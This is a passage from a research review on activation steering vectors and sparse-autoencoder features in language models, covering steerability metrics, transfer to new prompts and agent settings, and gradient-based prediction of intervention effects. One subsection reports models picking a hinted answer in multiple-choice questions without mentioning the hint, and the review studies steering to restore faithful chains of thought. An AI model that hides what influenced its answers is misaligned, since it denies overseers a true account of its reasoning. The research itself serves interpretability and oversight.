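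For each test question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged the results over the questions at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of that line is the vector's steerability. For example, if the average is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

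The slope can also be calculated for a single question, and these slopes varied widely within every dataset. They clustered around one positive value in a dataset on accepting a harmless change of goals, but formed two clusters in a dataset on preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. When one of the clusters lies below zero, very few questions have a slope near the average.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although the letters were randomized in the training data, the change-of-goals vector worked better when option B showed the trait, while a vector for self-awareness worked better when option A did. Vectors also tended to work better when the answer showing the trait was "Yes". The letter affected how far the vector moved the model's answer, in addition to any preference the model had for that letter before steering. Letter and wording explained much of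 the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Because of the letter bias, the average effect can also change when users order the options differently.

### The same questions under new instructions

Tan and colleagues changed the instructions by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait. For example, they used "You believe you are being watched by humans" to discourage the belief that no humans are watching. In some tests, they computed the vector from the plain questions and applied it to questions that began with such a sentence. In others, they computed the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the trait and applied it with a user message that discouraged it, or the other way round. They scaled the vectors to a common length to make the comparison fair.

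Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly easy to steer in the new one. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the datasets ranked in the same order. Steerability was lower on average under the new instructions, especially for Qwen, and a few datasets deviated far from the general pattern.

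Vectors that worked in the original setting generally kept working under new instructions. This finding is more useful than these correlations, which can be high even when effects shrink. If every vector lost half its effect under new instructions, the order of the datasets would not change and the correlation would be 1. Behaviours that steering does not change in either setting also raise the correlation, although they have no effect to carry over.

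Tan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors generalize "reasonably well", with exceptions for several concepts. Later work mainly cites the exceptions. Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites their work to support the claim that steering vectors work poorly in contexts unlike those they came from. The 2024 post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, which Braun and Tan wrote with several others, warns that many steering methods often fail to generalize beyond their training setup. But it adds that steering vectors tend to work on new distributions when they work on the original one, so testing a vector in a small set of contexts may be enough to show whether it is generally effective.

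This advice is reasonable for changes as mild as an added sentence, but riskier when the model behaves very differently in the new context. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors carried over better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the gap in behaviour and the share of the effect that survived. Even a weak relationship is a problem, because people usually steer a model towards something it does not already do.

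### Why one average direction can help and harm

A steering vector is an average over many training questions, each of which contributes one difference between two activations. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, trace much of the unreliability to differences that point in different directions. Two invented datasets with two-dimensional activations illustrate the problem. Every difference in them has length 5:

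| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (5, 0), (5, 0), (3, 4), (3, −4) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, −4), (−3, 4) |
| Steering vector (their average) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cosine of each difference with the vector | 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 |
| Average cosine | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Length of a difference ÷ length of the vector | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Suppose the later layers read the trait on each question along that question's own difference. Adding the vector then changes the reading by the vector's length times its cosine with that difference. The changes are 4, 4, 2.4 and 2.4 in dataset A, and 1.6, 1.6, 1.2 and −1.2 in dataset B. B's average change is therefore +0.8, even though the reading falls on one question in four. Multiplying the vector by four raises B's average to 3.2, the same as A's, but lowers the reading on the fourth question by 4.8.

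On new questions drawn from the same mixture, a vector would have the same average effect and fail on the same share of questions. Its average effect can therefore generalize well even though it poorly predicts the effect on any single question.

Braun and colleagues checked this on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. In datasets where the differences pointed in more similar directions, the vector had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way. The thesis also reports the ratio in the last row of the table, which is near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all differences in a dataset are equally long, the average cosine is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. By this measure, even the most steerable real datasets are closer to B than to A.

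Two other explanations fit the data less well. Differences of widely varying length could make a single strength too weak for some questions and too strong for others, but Braun found that, relative to their average, the lengths vary about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones. The 250 examples also seem to be enough for a good average, since for most datasets a vector from only 150 had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500. More examples of the same kind would hardly change the vector, just as more questions like those in dataset B would leave its average at (2, 0).

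A direction other than the average might do better. Braun found that trained classifiers could completely separate the two kinds of activation, even in datasets where the steering vector separated them poorly. This is weak evidence, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

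### Seven ways to build the vector

The problem may lie in how researchers bring out the trait. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, each with a different combination of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. They then tested every vector on the same plain questions.

All seven prompt types worked on average, and none was clearly best. Across all datasets, about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 29% to 43% by prompt type. This share varied more by dataset, from 3% to 50%. It was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six most steerable datasets and around half for the six least steerable, where some prompt types had a negative average effect.

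Vectors built from the same questions but different prompt types had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost at right angles. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but Braun found that their effects on individual questions matched much less closely. The vector built only from worked examples tended to work on questions where many of the others did not.

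If half the questions respond to a push along the first axis and half to a push along the second, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average effect, even though they are at right angles and move different questions. So two methods can agree about how steerable a behaviour is without having found the same feature. The independent evidence that Ladyman asks for would have to include agreement about which inputs respond.

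Directional agreement is a useful predictor for comparing behaviours under one type of prompt, but a poor one for choosing between types. When the prompts contained an instruction and no filled-in answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten examples were nearly enough to determine the vector, but those vectors steered no more reliably. A likely reason is that every pair of prompts contained the same contrast between two instructions, so part of each difference came from the instruction itself. A researcher can therefore raise agreement without improving the vector.

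### Forecasts from the discovery data

If the discovery data reveal which vectors will be reliable, a user can discard the bad ones early. Braun and colleagues used a second predictor, the discriminability index d′. To calculate it, one projects the training activations onto the steering vector and compares the gap between the two groups with their spread:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

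If the averages are −1 and +1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped groups, about 2% of the activations with the trait fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared four predictors on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 26 datasets on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They calculated the predictors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

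SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

It resembles d′ but counts the spread in every direction, not only along the steering vector. The four predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | What it measures | Correlation with steerability, by model | Correlation after controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the two groups relative to their spread | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 |
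| Mean alignment | Average cosine between the differences and the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the differences effectively fill | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. That is strong enough to rank candidate vectors, but too weak to be sure that a given one will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not change the system prompt or the task, so the forecasts cover only new questions from the same datasets.

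Some of the correlation might be automatic. Steerability is the effect per unit of strength, and one unit adds the whole vector, so a longer vector will usually have higher steerability. The vector's length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. But on the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than its parts did for five of the six models. Length is also a poor explanation for the result about questions whose answers move the wrong way, because lengthening a vector changes how far an answer moves more than it changes the direction.

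To find out why the signal-to-noise ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations that contained one true direction for the trait and many distracting ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction, but it had little to do with how much the distracting directions overlapped. They conclude that steering works to the extent that the average recovers the true direction.

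This only partly explains the results in real models, because the artificial data had a single true direction by design. A low ratio in a real model could mean that the average has missed such a direction, which calls for better data, or that the behaviour has none, which calls for an intervention that varies with the input. Braun favours the second reading, and the finding that vectors stop changing after about 150 examples supports it.

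Good separation may not be enough either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but can be steered only in late layers, where they align with the model's output. The paper's measure of this alignment had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering.

### Using the forecasts

*Sweep Less, Steer More* used d′ to choose which layers to steer in three newer models. It tested five steering strengths at only the three layers with the highest d′, rather than at each of 22 layers. This took 15 runs instead of 110 and typically kept 97% of the improvement that the full search achieved on new multiple-choice questions. Some improvements were large. For example, Gemma 2 9B chose the smaller immediate reward on 24% of test questions without steering and on 98% with it.

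The method was less successful for hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the three chosen layers raised the share of hallucinated answers from 36% to 66%, while steering at the best layer raised it to 80%. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the chosen layers lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 86% to 82%, a difference of only two answers on 50 test questions.

Predicting success on single questions is harder. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tested whether an activation's position along the steering direction shows if steering worked on a given question. It did for datasets with a high d′ but not for those with a low one. High-d′ datasets also have fewer questions that move the wrong way, so the check works mainly on datasets where users have less need for it. It was also unreliable in open-ended generation, a new task. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead predicts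 success from measurements of the steered run itself, such as how far the activations have moved and how much of that movement follows the vector. A user could then stop a failing attempt, but only after steering has started.

Steerability depends on more than the dataset. Tan and colleagues called it mostly a property of the dataset because the behaviours that were easier to steer in Llama also tended to be easier to steer in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.769 on the plain questions and 0.586 under changed instructions. But Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve and some got worse. A user who changes the model or the method should therefore repeat the test.

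Forecasts for SAE features are less developed. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features related to refusal and measured the smallest steering strength at which each raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was strongest, at −0.546, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It was between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared in the deepest layer they tested in Gemma 2 2B. The forecast ranks features by the strength they need but gives almost no information about the actual values.

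Khan and colleagues suggest that a feature with close neighbours steers easily because pushing along its direction also pushes along theirs. If they are right, some of the refusals come from features other than the one the researcher chose. Steering such a feature could then be a worse test of its label than steering one that needs a stronger push. Khan and colleagues leave measuring these side effects to later work.

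## Do effects hold in new tasks and settings?

People usually want to use a steering vector on prompts unlike the ones that produced it. They may build it from short questions and apply it to emails, or test it in chat and then use it in an agent. Four studies from 2026 measure the effects of steering vectors after such changes. The vectors often still work, and a few work better. When one works less well, its effect may be gone or it may only need a different strength, and most of the experiments don't show which.

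### Rewording the prompt

A function vector is a steering vector for a whole task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To build one, a researcher runs the model on prompts with worked examples of the task and on the same prompts without them, then subtracts the average last-token activations without examples from the average with examples. If the vector works, adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples makes the model do the task as if it had seen examples.

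In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors for 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is", "What is the antonym of X?" and the code-like "antonym(X) =". Nadaf tested each template's vector on that template and on the other seven. The tests on other templates gave 56 transfers per task in each model, or 4,032 in total.

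For tasks where the vectors worked on their own templates, accuracy averaged only 0.019 to 0.058 lower on the other templates, depending on the model. Wording style made no detectable difference. A vector from a plain sentence did about as well on a code-like template as on another plain sentence.

These accuracies include questions that the model gets right without steering, so they can hide a loss in the steering effect. The table covers five of the tasks for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the ratio of the two steered accuracies after subtracting the unsteered accuracy from each, much as Tan and colleagues compare a vector transferred from another setting with one made in the setting being tested.

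| Task | No steering | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 111% |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 102% |
| Capital of a country | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 94% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 75% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 35% |

For translation into Spanish, accuracy was 0.656, but almost two-thirds of the improvement from steering had disappeared. Nadaf attributes this to a few templates that produced weak vectors. In general, a vector's accuracy on its own template predicted its accuracy on others well, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.93. Quality varied a lot between templates. On antonyms, the vector from "X has the opposite meaning of" reached an accuracy of 0.10 on its own template, while the one from "Given the word X, the antonym is" reached 0.92.

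Part of that correlation probably comes from differences between tasks, because some tasks are easier than others whatever the template. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in accuracy on new templates. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

Nadaf searches over a range of layers and strengths and reports the best accuracy. If a vector needed twice the strength on a new template, the search could find that strength, and the table would show no loss of accuracy.

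### New hints and new questions

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, changed both the questions and part of the situation described in the prompt. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Overseers can read it to learn why the model chose an answer, but only if it mentions what influenced the choice. For example, if a prompt says that a Stanford professor favours option B, the model may choose B without mentioning the professor.

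Nguyen and colleagues wanted to make models mention such hints. They took multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (many academic subjects) and BBH (mostly reasoning problems) and added one of four hints, all pointing to a wrong answer: the professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a clue about how to fool the grader, or a tip from an unethical source. They built each vector by contrasting responses that mentioned the hint with responses that didn't.

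They then tested each hint's vector on all four hints, using GPQA questions. They also tested each dataset's vector on all three datasets, using the professor hint. Another language model judged whether each response mentioned the hint.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. There, with the professor hint, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Vectors made from other datasets or hints worked about as well as vectors made for the setting being tested. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the vector made for the new setting (0.87 for hints and 0.97 for datasets), but only weakly with its own effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). A vector from GPQA, where steering has little effect, should therefore work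 well on MMLU.

The two high correlations are somewhat inflated because Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects on the same questions and against the same unsteered responses, so the measurements share chance errors. When they measured the effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets, partly because the samples were smaller. After a correction for sample size, the data are consistent with a perfect correlation in both cases, but the correction is imprecise for hints, so the result for datasets is more secure.

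This is compatible with the function-vector results, where a vector's performance on its own template did predict its performance elsewhere. Some of Nadaf's templates produced much worse vectors than others, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' vectors for a given model were about equally good, so most of the variation came from where they were applied. Screening vectors in their original setting can therefore discard some that work elsewhere. In Qwen 3.5 9B, it would have discarded the vectors from BBH and MMLU, which had almost no effect on their own datasets but raised the share of mentions on GPQA.

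A vector can also make responses mention a hint more often without bringing the same benefit in every setting. On MMLU, 29% of responses began to mention the hint under steering and 3% stopped. On GPQA, 22% began and 16% stopped, so much of the effect there was to change which responses mentioned the hint. Steering was meant to reduce cases where the model picks the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Among responses that picked the hinted answer, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5% on MMLU, but only from 39% to 37% on GPQA. Most of the extra mentions on GPQA came in responses that hadn't followed the hint.

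### From short answers to emails

A larger change is to ask for a different kind of text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles, including formal tone, rhyme, emojis and the style of a tweet. For each style, they instructed Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to use or avoid the style when answering short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and contrasted the two sets of answers.

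For each vector, the researchers tried two layers and a range of strengths on five of the short questions, and kept the setting that gave the strongest style while the text stayed coherent. They then used the vectors on 125 summaries and 100 emails from PLUME, a benchmark for matching a user's writing preferences.

Subbiah and colleagues define the transfer gap as the style score on short questions minus the score on the writing task, so a positive gap means that the style became weaker. In both models, addressing the reader in the second person and organizing the text under headers transferred poorly. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails. They suggest that a strong personal style is less natural in a summary because summaries are impersonal.

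By contrast, the tweet style was among the ten least effective styles on short questions in both models, but it became much stronger in summaries, so anyone who judged the vector by short questions alone would have discarded it.

The transfer gap is a rough measure, though, because it compares how strong a style is in two kinds of text, not how much steering changes it. Suppose that unsteered summaries score 40 out of 100 for resembling a tweet, because they are short, and unsteered answers score 10. If steering adds 20 points to each, the scores are 60 and 30, and the gap is −30 even though steering had the same effect on both. The judges also differed, with GPT-4.1 mini scoring the short answers from 0 to 100 and GPT-4o scoring the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gaps may come from the judges. Luck may also explain some of the positive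 gaps, since a setting that scores best on five questions will usually do a little worse on others.

Their tests with several vectors at once involve another kind of new setting, because each vector acts on activations that another vector has already changed. On the original short questions, adding a second style lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how they combined the vectors. Some methods averaged the two vectors, which halves the strength of each, so a weaker style is expected. But reduced strength can't explain the losses when they added both vectors at full strength in different layers. Scores still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama, and the text often became incoherent.

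### Chat and agents on a dose-response curve

Measuring an effect at many strengths distinguishes a weak effect from a poorly chosen strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, did this for vectors that make a model refuse requests. In the chat setting, the model receives a single request. In the agent setting, the same request appears in a prompt that describes a set of tools, and the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. The tools are dummies that return fixed results. The agent prompts are three to five times as long as the chat prompts.

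A dose-response curve shows how an effect grows with the dose. Pharmacologists use it for drugs, and for steering the dose is the strength. The curve is typically S-shaped, with little effect at first, then a steep rise and finally a plateau. Pinto fits a curve with four parameters, which in its usual form is

effect(s) = low + (high − low) / (1 + (m/s)ʰ)

Here s is the strength, low and high are the two levels the curve connects, and h is the curve's steepness. The midpoint m is the strength that produces half of the full effect. Tan and colleagues' steerability is the slope of a line over a small range of strengths, so it doesn't show whether the midpoint or the plateau changed.

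In Gemma 3 12B, the intervention reaches half of its maximum effect at a strength of about 2,320 units in chat and 1,434 with the agent, which is 62% of the chat strength. Someone who found 2,320 to be a good strength in chat and kept it for the agent would therefore get more refusals than intended.

The usual way to compare two settings is to divide the effect in one by the effect in the other at the same strength. To see why this misleads, assume that Gemma's two curves have the same plateau and a steepness of 4, and differ only in their midpoints. The effects, as shares of the maximum, would then be:

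| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect with the agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 19% | 5.7 |
| 1,434 | 13% | 50% | 3.9 |
| 2,320 | 50% | 87% | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 91% | 99% | 1.1 |

From the same pair of curves, a researcher who tested only at a strength of 1,000 would report that the vector is almost six times as effective in the agent as in chat, while one who tested only at 4,096 would report hardly any difference. A ratio of 2 is also ambiguous, since it can come from a lower midpoint or from a plateau twice as high. If the midpoint is lower, the user can get the old effect back by lowering the strength, but if the plateau is higher, the vector can have a larger effect than it ever could in chat.

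Real curves also differ in shape, so the ratio can cross 1 as the strength changes. It ranged from 10.05 to 0.835 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.067 to 1.108 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same vector in the same model can therefore appear to have a larger effect with the agent at one strength and a smaller effect at another.

Measured by their midpoints, the models shift in different directions:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint with the agent | Agent ÷ chat |
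|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |

The units mean different things in different models, so only the last column is comparable between rows. The small difference in Qwen 2.5 3B is within the margin of error. Llama is the only model whose midpoint rose, and that result is less certain than the two large falls. When Pinto left out the highest strengths, the estimated rise remained, but its confidence interval just included zero. Pinto also tried to induce refusals in OLMo 2 7B but excluded that run because only about 1% of the model's agent responses were coherent at the highest strength, which distorted the fitted midpoint.

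There is still no formula for transporting a strength from chat to an agent, in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense, so users have to try several strengths in the new setting. Activations are roughly 10% shorter in the agent setting, so the same vector makes a larger relative change. This predicts a lower midpoint in every model, but Llama's was higher. Pinto also tried to forecast the shift in Gemma from measurements taken before generating any steered text. The preregistered forecast was that the midpoint would be higher with the agent, but it was 38% lower.

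Besides the difference in tools, the chat prompts contain an instruction that encourages the model to comply, and the agent prompts do not. Without that instruction, a weaker intervention may be enough to make the model refuse, which could explain part of the lower midpoints in Gemma and Qwen, though not the higher one in Llama. An earlier experiment found no clear effect from removing the instruction, but it tested one model at one strength, so it is only weak evidence against this explanation.

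### A lost effect or a wrong strength

If only the midpoint has moved, the intervention still has its effect but needs recalibrating. If the plateau has dropped, no strength will restore the full effect. In Pinto's experiments, the fitted plateaus in chat and with the agent differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the vectors mainly needed recalibrating. This is limited evidence, though, because refusal has a natural ceiling. A strong enough push may make a model refuse everything in any setting, and the plateaus would then agree whatever the vector represented. A behaviour without such a ceiling would be a harder test.

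The other three studies differ in how they handled strength, and so in what they could have detected:

| Study | Strength in the new setting | Can it detect a lost effect? | Can it detect a need for a new strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | The best of a wide range | Yes | No |
| Subbiah and colleagues | The one tuned on short questions | Not separately | Not separately |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same three values everywhere | Only within that range | Only within that range |

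Because Nadaf searched for the best strength, the loss of effect on Spanish translation is probably real. The search also means that the good results on the other tasks apply to users who can retune the strength. Users who keep the original strength might get considerably worse results.

Subbiah and colleagues measured what happens when users don't retune the strength for a new task, which is a realistic case. But a style that faded in emails might have come back at a higher strength, and the tweet style might have grown in summaries because they need a lower strength. Retuning the strength on a few of the emails and summaries, then testing on the rest, would show whether the wrong strength explains these changes.

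The faithfulness results are the hardest to interpret. In Gemma 3 12B, the effect on MMLU was 28 percentage points at strength 2.5, 26 at strength 5 and 28 at strength 7.5. The effect may already have plateaued. If so, the smaller effects on BBH and GPQA reflect lower plateaus, and a stronger intervention would not increase those effects.

But Pinto's refusal vector needed 2,320 units to reach half its effect in the same model. Both studies scale their vectors to length one, so the strengths are in the same units, though the behaviours and layers differ and the two curves need not match. Still, strengths of 2.5 to 7.5 are so much smaller that one would expect them to lie near the bottom of a curve, where the effect should grow with strength. A flat effect at such low strengths could also mean that the vector's direction hardly matters and almost any small disturbance makes this model mention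 hints more often. That would also explain why vectors at right angles to one another worked equally well. Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways of building the vector, and all four raised mentions on MMLU by 24 to 28 points, but they did not include a random vector of the same length in the comparison. If a random vector did as well, the transfer across datasets would not be evidence of a shared feature for faithfulness.

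## Does a feature's activity predict what intervening on it will do?

On current evidence, an SAE feature's activity is a poor guide to the effects of intervening on the feature, even on prompts much like those used to find it. Yet researchers usually rely on activity to choose features, looking for ones whose activity rises and falls with some behaviour and reading the texts that activate them most, before steering with them or ablating them. Small trial interventions, or calculations that approximate them, are much better guides.

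*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the usual shortcut of steering with the features whose activity correlates best with the target behaviour. Across several steering methods and tasks, the most correlated features were not the best ones to steer with. Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this.

### Why activity data leave the effect open

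Suppose a researcher has two discovery prompts, and activations consist of only two numbers. Both prompts are in English, and the second number, which tracks the language, is 3 each time:

| | First number (x₁) | Second number (x₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The later layers may simply compute output = x₁. But the data fit

output = x₁ + t(x₂ − 3)

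equally well for any value of t, because the bracket is zero on both prompts. Every correlation, rank test or fitted line comes out the same whatever t is. Now the researcher steers by adding 1 to the second number. The output changes by t, which could be 0, 50 or −50, so the data determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

Guo and colleagues prove the same for activations of any length. If an edit moves the activation even partly in a direction along which the discovery prompts never differ, researchers can't determine its effect from those prompts and their outputs unless they can rule out some response functions in advance. Activity data are on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, which covers association but not intervention.

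Real edits nearly always move the activation this way. A token's activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven prompts can differ along at most ten directions. For a typical steering edit, the part outside those directions had more than 99.9% of the edit's length. Larger groups would cover more directions, but even a thousand English prompts would not cover a direction along which activations vary only between languages.

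The proof applies to someone who has only recorded activations and outputs. Anyone who can run the model can do better, by calculating how sensitive its output is to each number in the activation. This set of sensitivities is the gradient, and the predicted effect of an edit, which Guo and colleagues call its attribution, is

predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

If a feature has the value 5 on some prompt, and the output there rises by 0.02 for each unit added along the feature's direction, zero ablation should lower the output by 0.1. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives this rate of change (the gradient) for every feature in the dictionary, and multiplying it by each feature's value predicts the effect of ablation. Testing the features by ablation would take a separate run for each. The prediction is exact only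 for tiny edits, because the gradient changes as the activation moves.

### Three sources of error in a probe

A probe here is a straight line, fitted across prompts, that relates the output to how far the last token's activation lies along a feature's direction. If the output is 2 higher for each extra unit, the probe implies that removing three units will lower it by 6. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between this predicted change and the attribution consists of exactly three terms.

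The Stein residual arises from curvature. Suppose the output is x³, and x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest. A linear probe fitted to these points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. A small increase in x therefore has three times the effect that the probe predicts.

The omitted-variable term arises because a probe's estimate of a feature's effect includes the effects of anything correlated with that feature. In the earlier refusal example, directions a and b always had the same value but the later layers used only b, so a probe on direction a would predict a full effect where steering along a has none. The term also covers edits in places the probe doesn't read. If a researcher ablates a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, a probe on the last token predicts no change, but the ablation may change the answer.

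The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation and clamping, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. Suppose a feature has the value 4 on one prompt in four and zero on the others, and the output changes by 1 per unit of the feature where it is active and not at all elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 4 on the active prompt, or by 1 on average across all four. But multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average sensitivity (0.25) gives only −0.25. This mistake is easy to make with SAE features because many are active on few tokens. Plain steering avoids it because the edit is the same everywhere.

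In the ablation experiments, most of the error came from curvature and from other activity that accompanies the feature. The edit-gradient covariance made up 2% to 11% of the combined size of the three terms.

### Predictions against measured effects

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on SAEs for four models. Their eleven tasks include naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, and adding two numbers. They used about 7,000 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer.

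The probes greatly overestimated the effects of steering. For features chosen by FDFI, a statistical test of their activity, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the effect the probe implied, depending on the model. For the features with the steepest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step.

They then ablated single features and compared the change in the output with three predictions. One used the prompt's own gradient. Another used the average gradient of other prompts with the same task, answer and length, and the third used the probe. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability:

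| Model | Right sign, own gradient | Right sign, probe | Error, own gradient | Error, other prompts' gradient | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.308 |

The last-token probe matched the sign of the gradient in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is below chance partly because a prediction of no change counts as a miss, and the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive on the last token. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all the tokens in the prompt, which nearly eliminated predictions of no change. The signs these probes predicted still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, so their accuracy on sign ranges from fair to no better than chance. They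 also still overstate the size of the effect.

Ablating a feature that FDFI ranks highly can have less effect than ablating one it ranks much lower. For example, Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the one it ranked first changes the probability to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the first-ranked feature's edit is four times as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after they had the overall results, using a rule that required the gradient to have chosen the more effective set of features. Only one combination of model and task qualified, so the example is not evidence of how common the problem is. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature had less effect for Lebanon and Italy, raising the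 probability of "Arabic" by 0.014 and of "Italian" by 0.007.

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence. They chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their effects were also larger than those of FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but that advantage could be due to the particular tasks tested.

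All these results concern new prompts of the same kind. Guo and colleagues split the prompts at random within each task, so the sets used for selection and measurement share templates and draw on the same lists of countries and people. They had to remove ten prompts that appeared in both sets. The most accurate predictions also use the gradient from the same prompt on which the researcher intervenes. Predicting the effect this way takes less compute than running the intervention on that prompt, but it doesn't show that an effect measured in one context will appear in another.

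The predictions made with other prompts' gradients come closer to testing transfer. In the two Gemma models, using another prompt's gradient increased the error by only 11% and 19%. In GPT-2 the error doubled, and in Llama it nearly quadrupled, though it remained far below the probe's. But these gradients came from prompts with the same answer and even the same length. Using gradients from another template or task would be an informative next step.

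Attribution is also less accurate for large edits. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction at its maximum observed activation, the attribution missed the measured effect by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected features. At five times the maximum, the share was 65% to 74%. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, where a gradient would probably predict the result poorly.

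### Choosing features by their output

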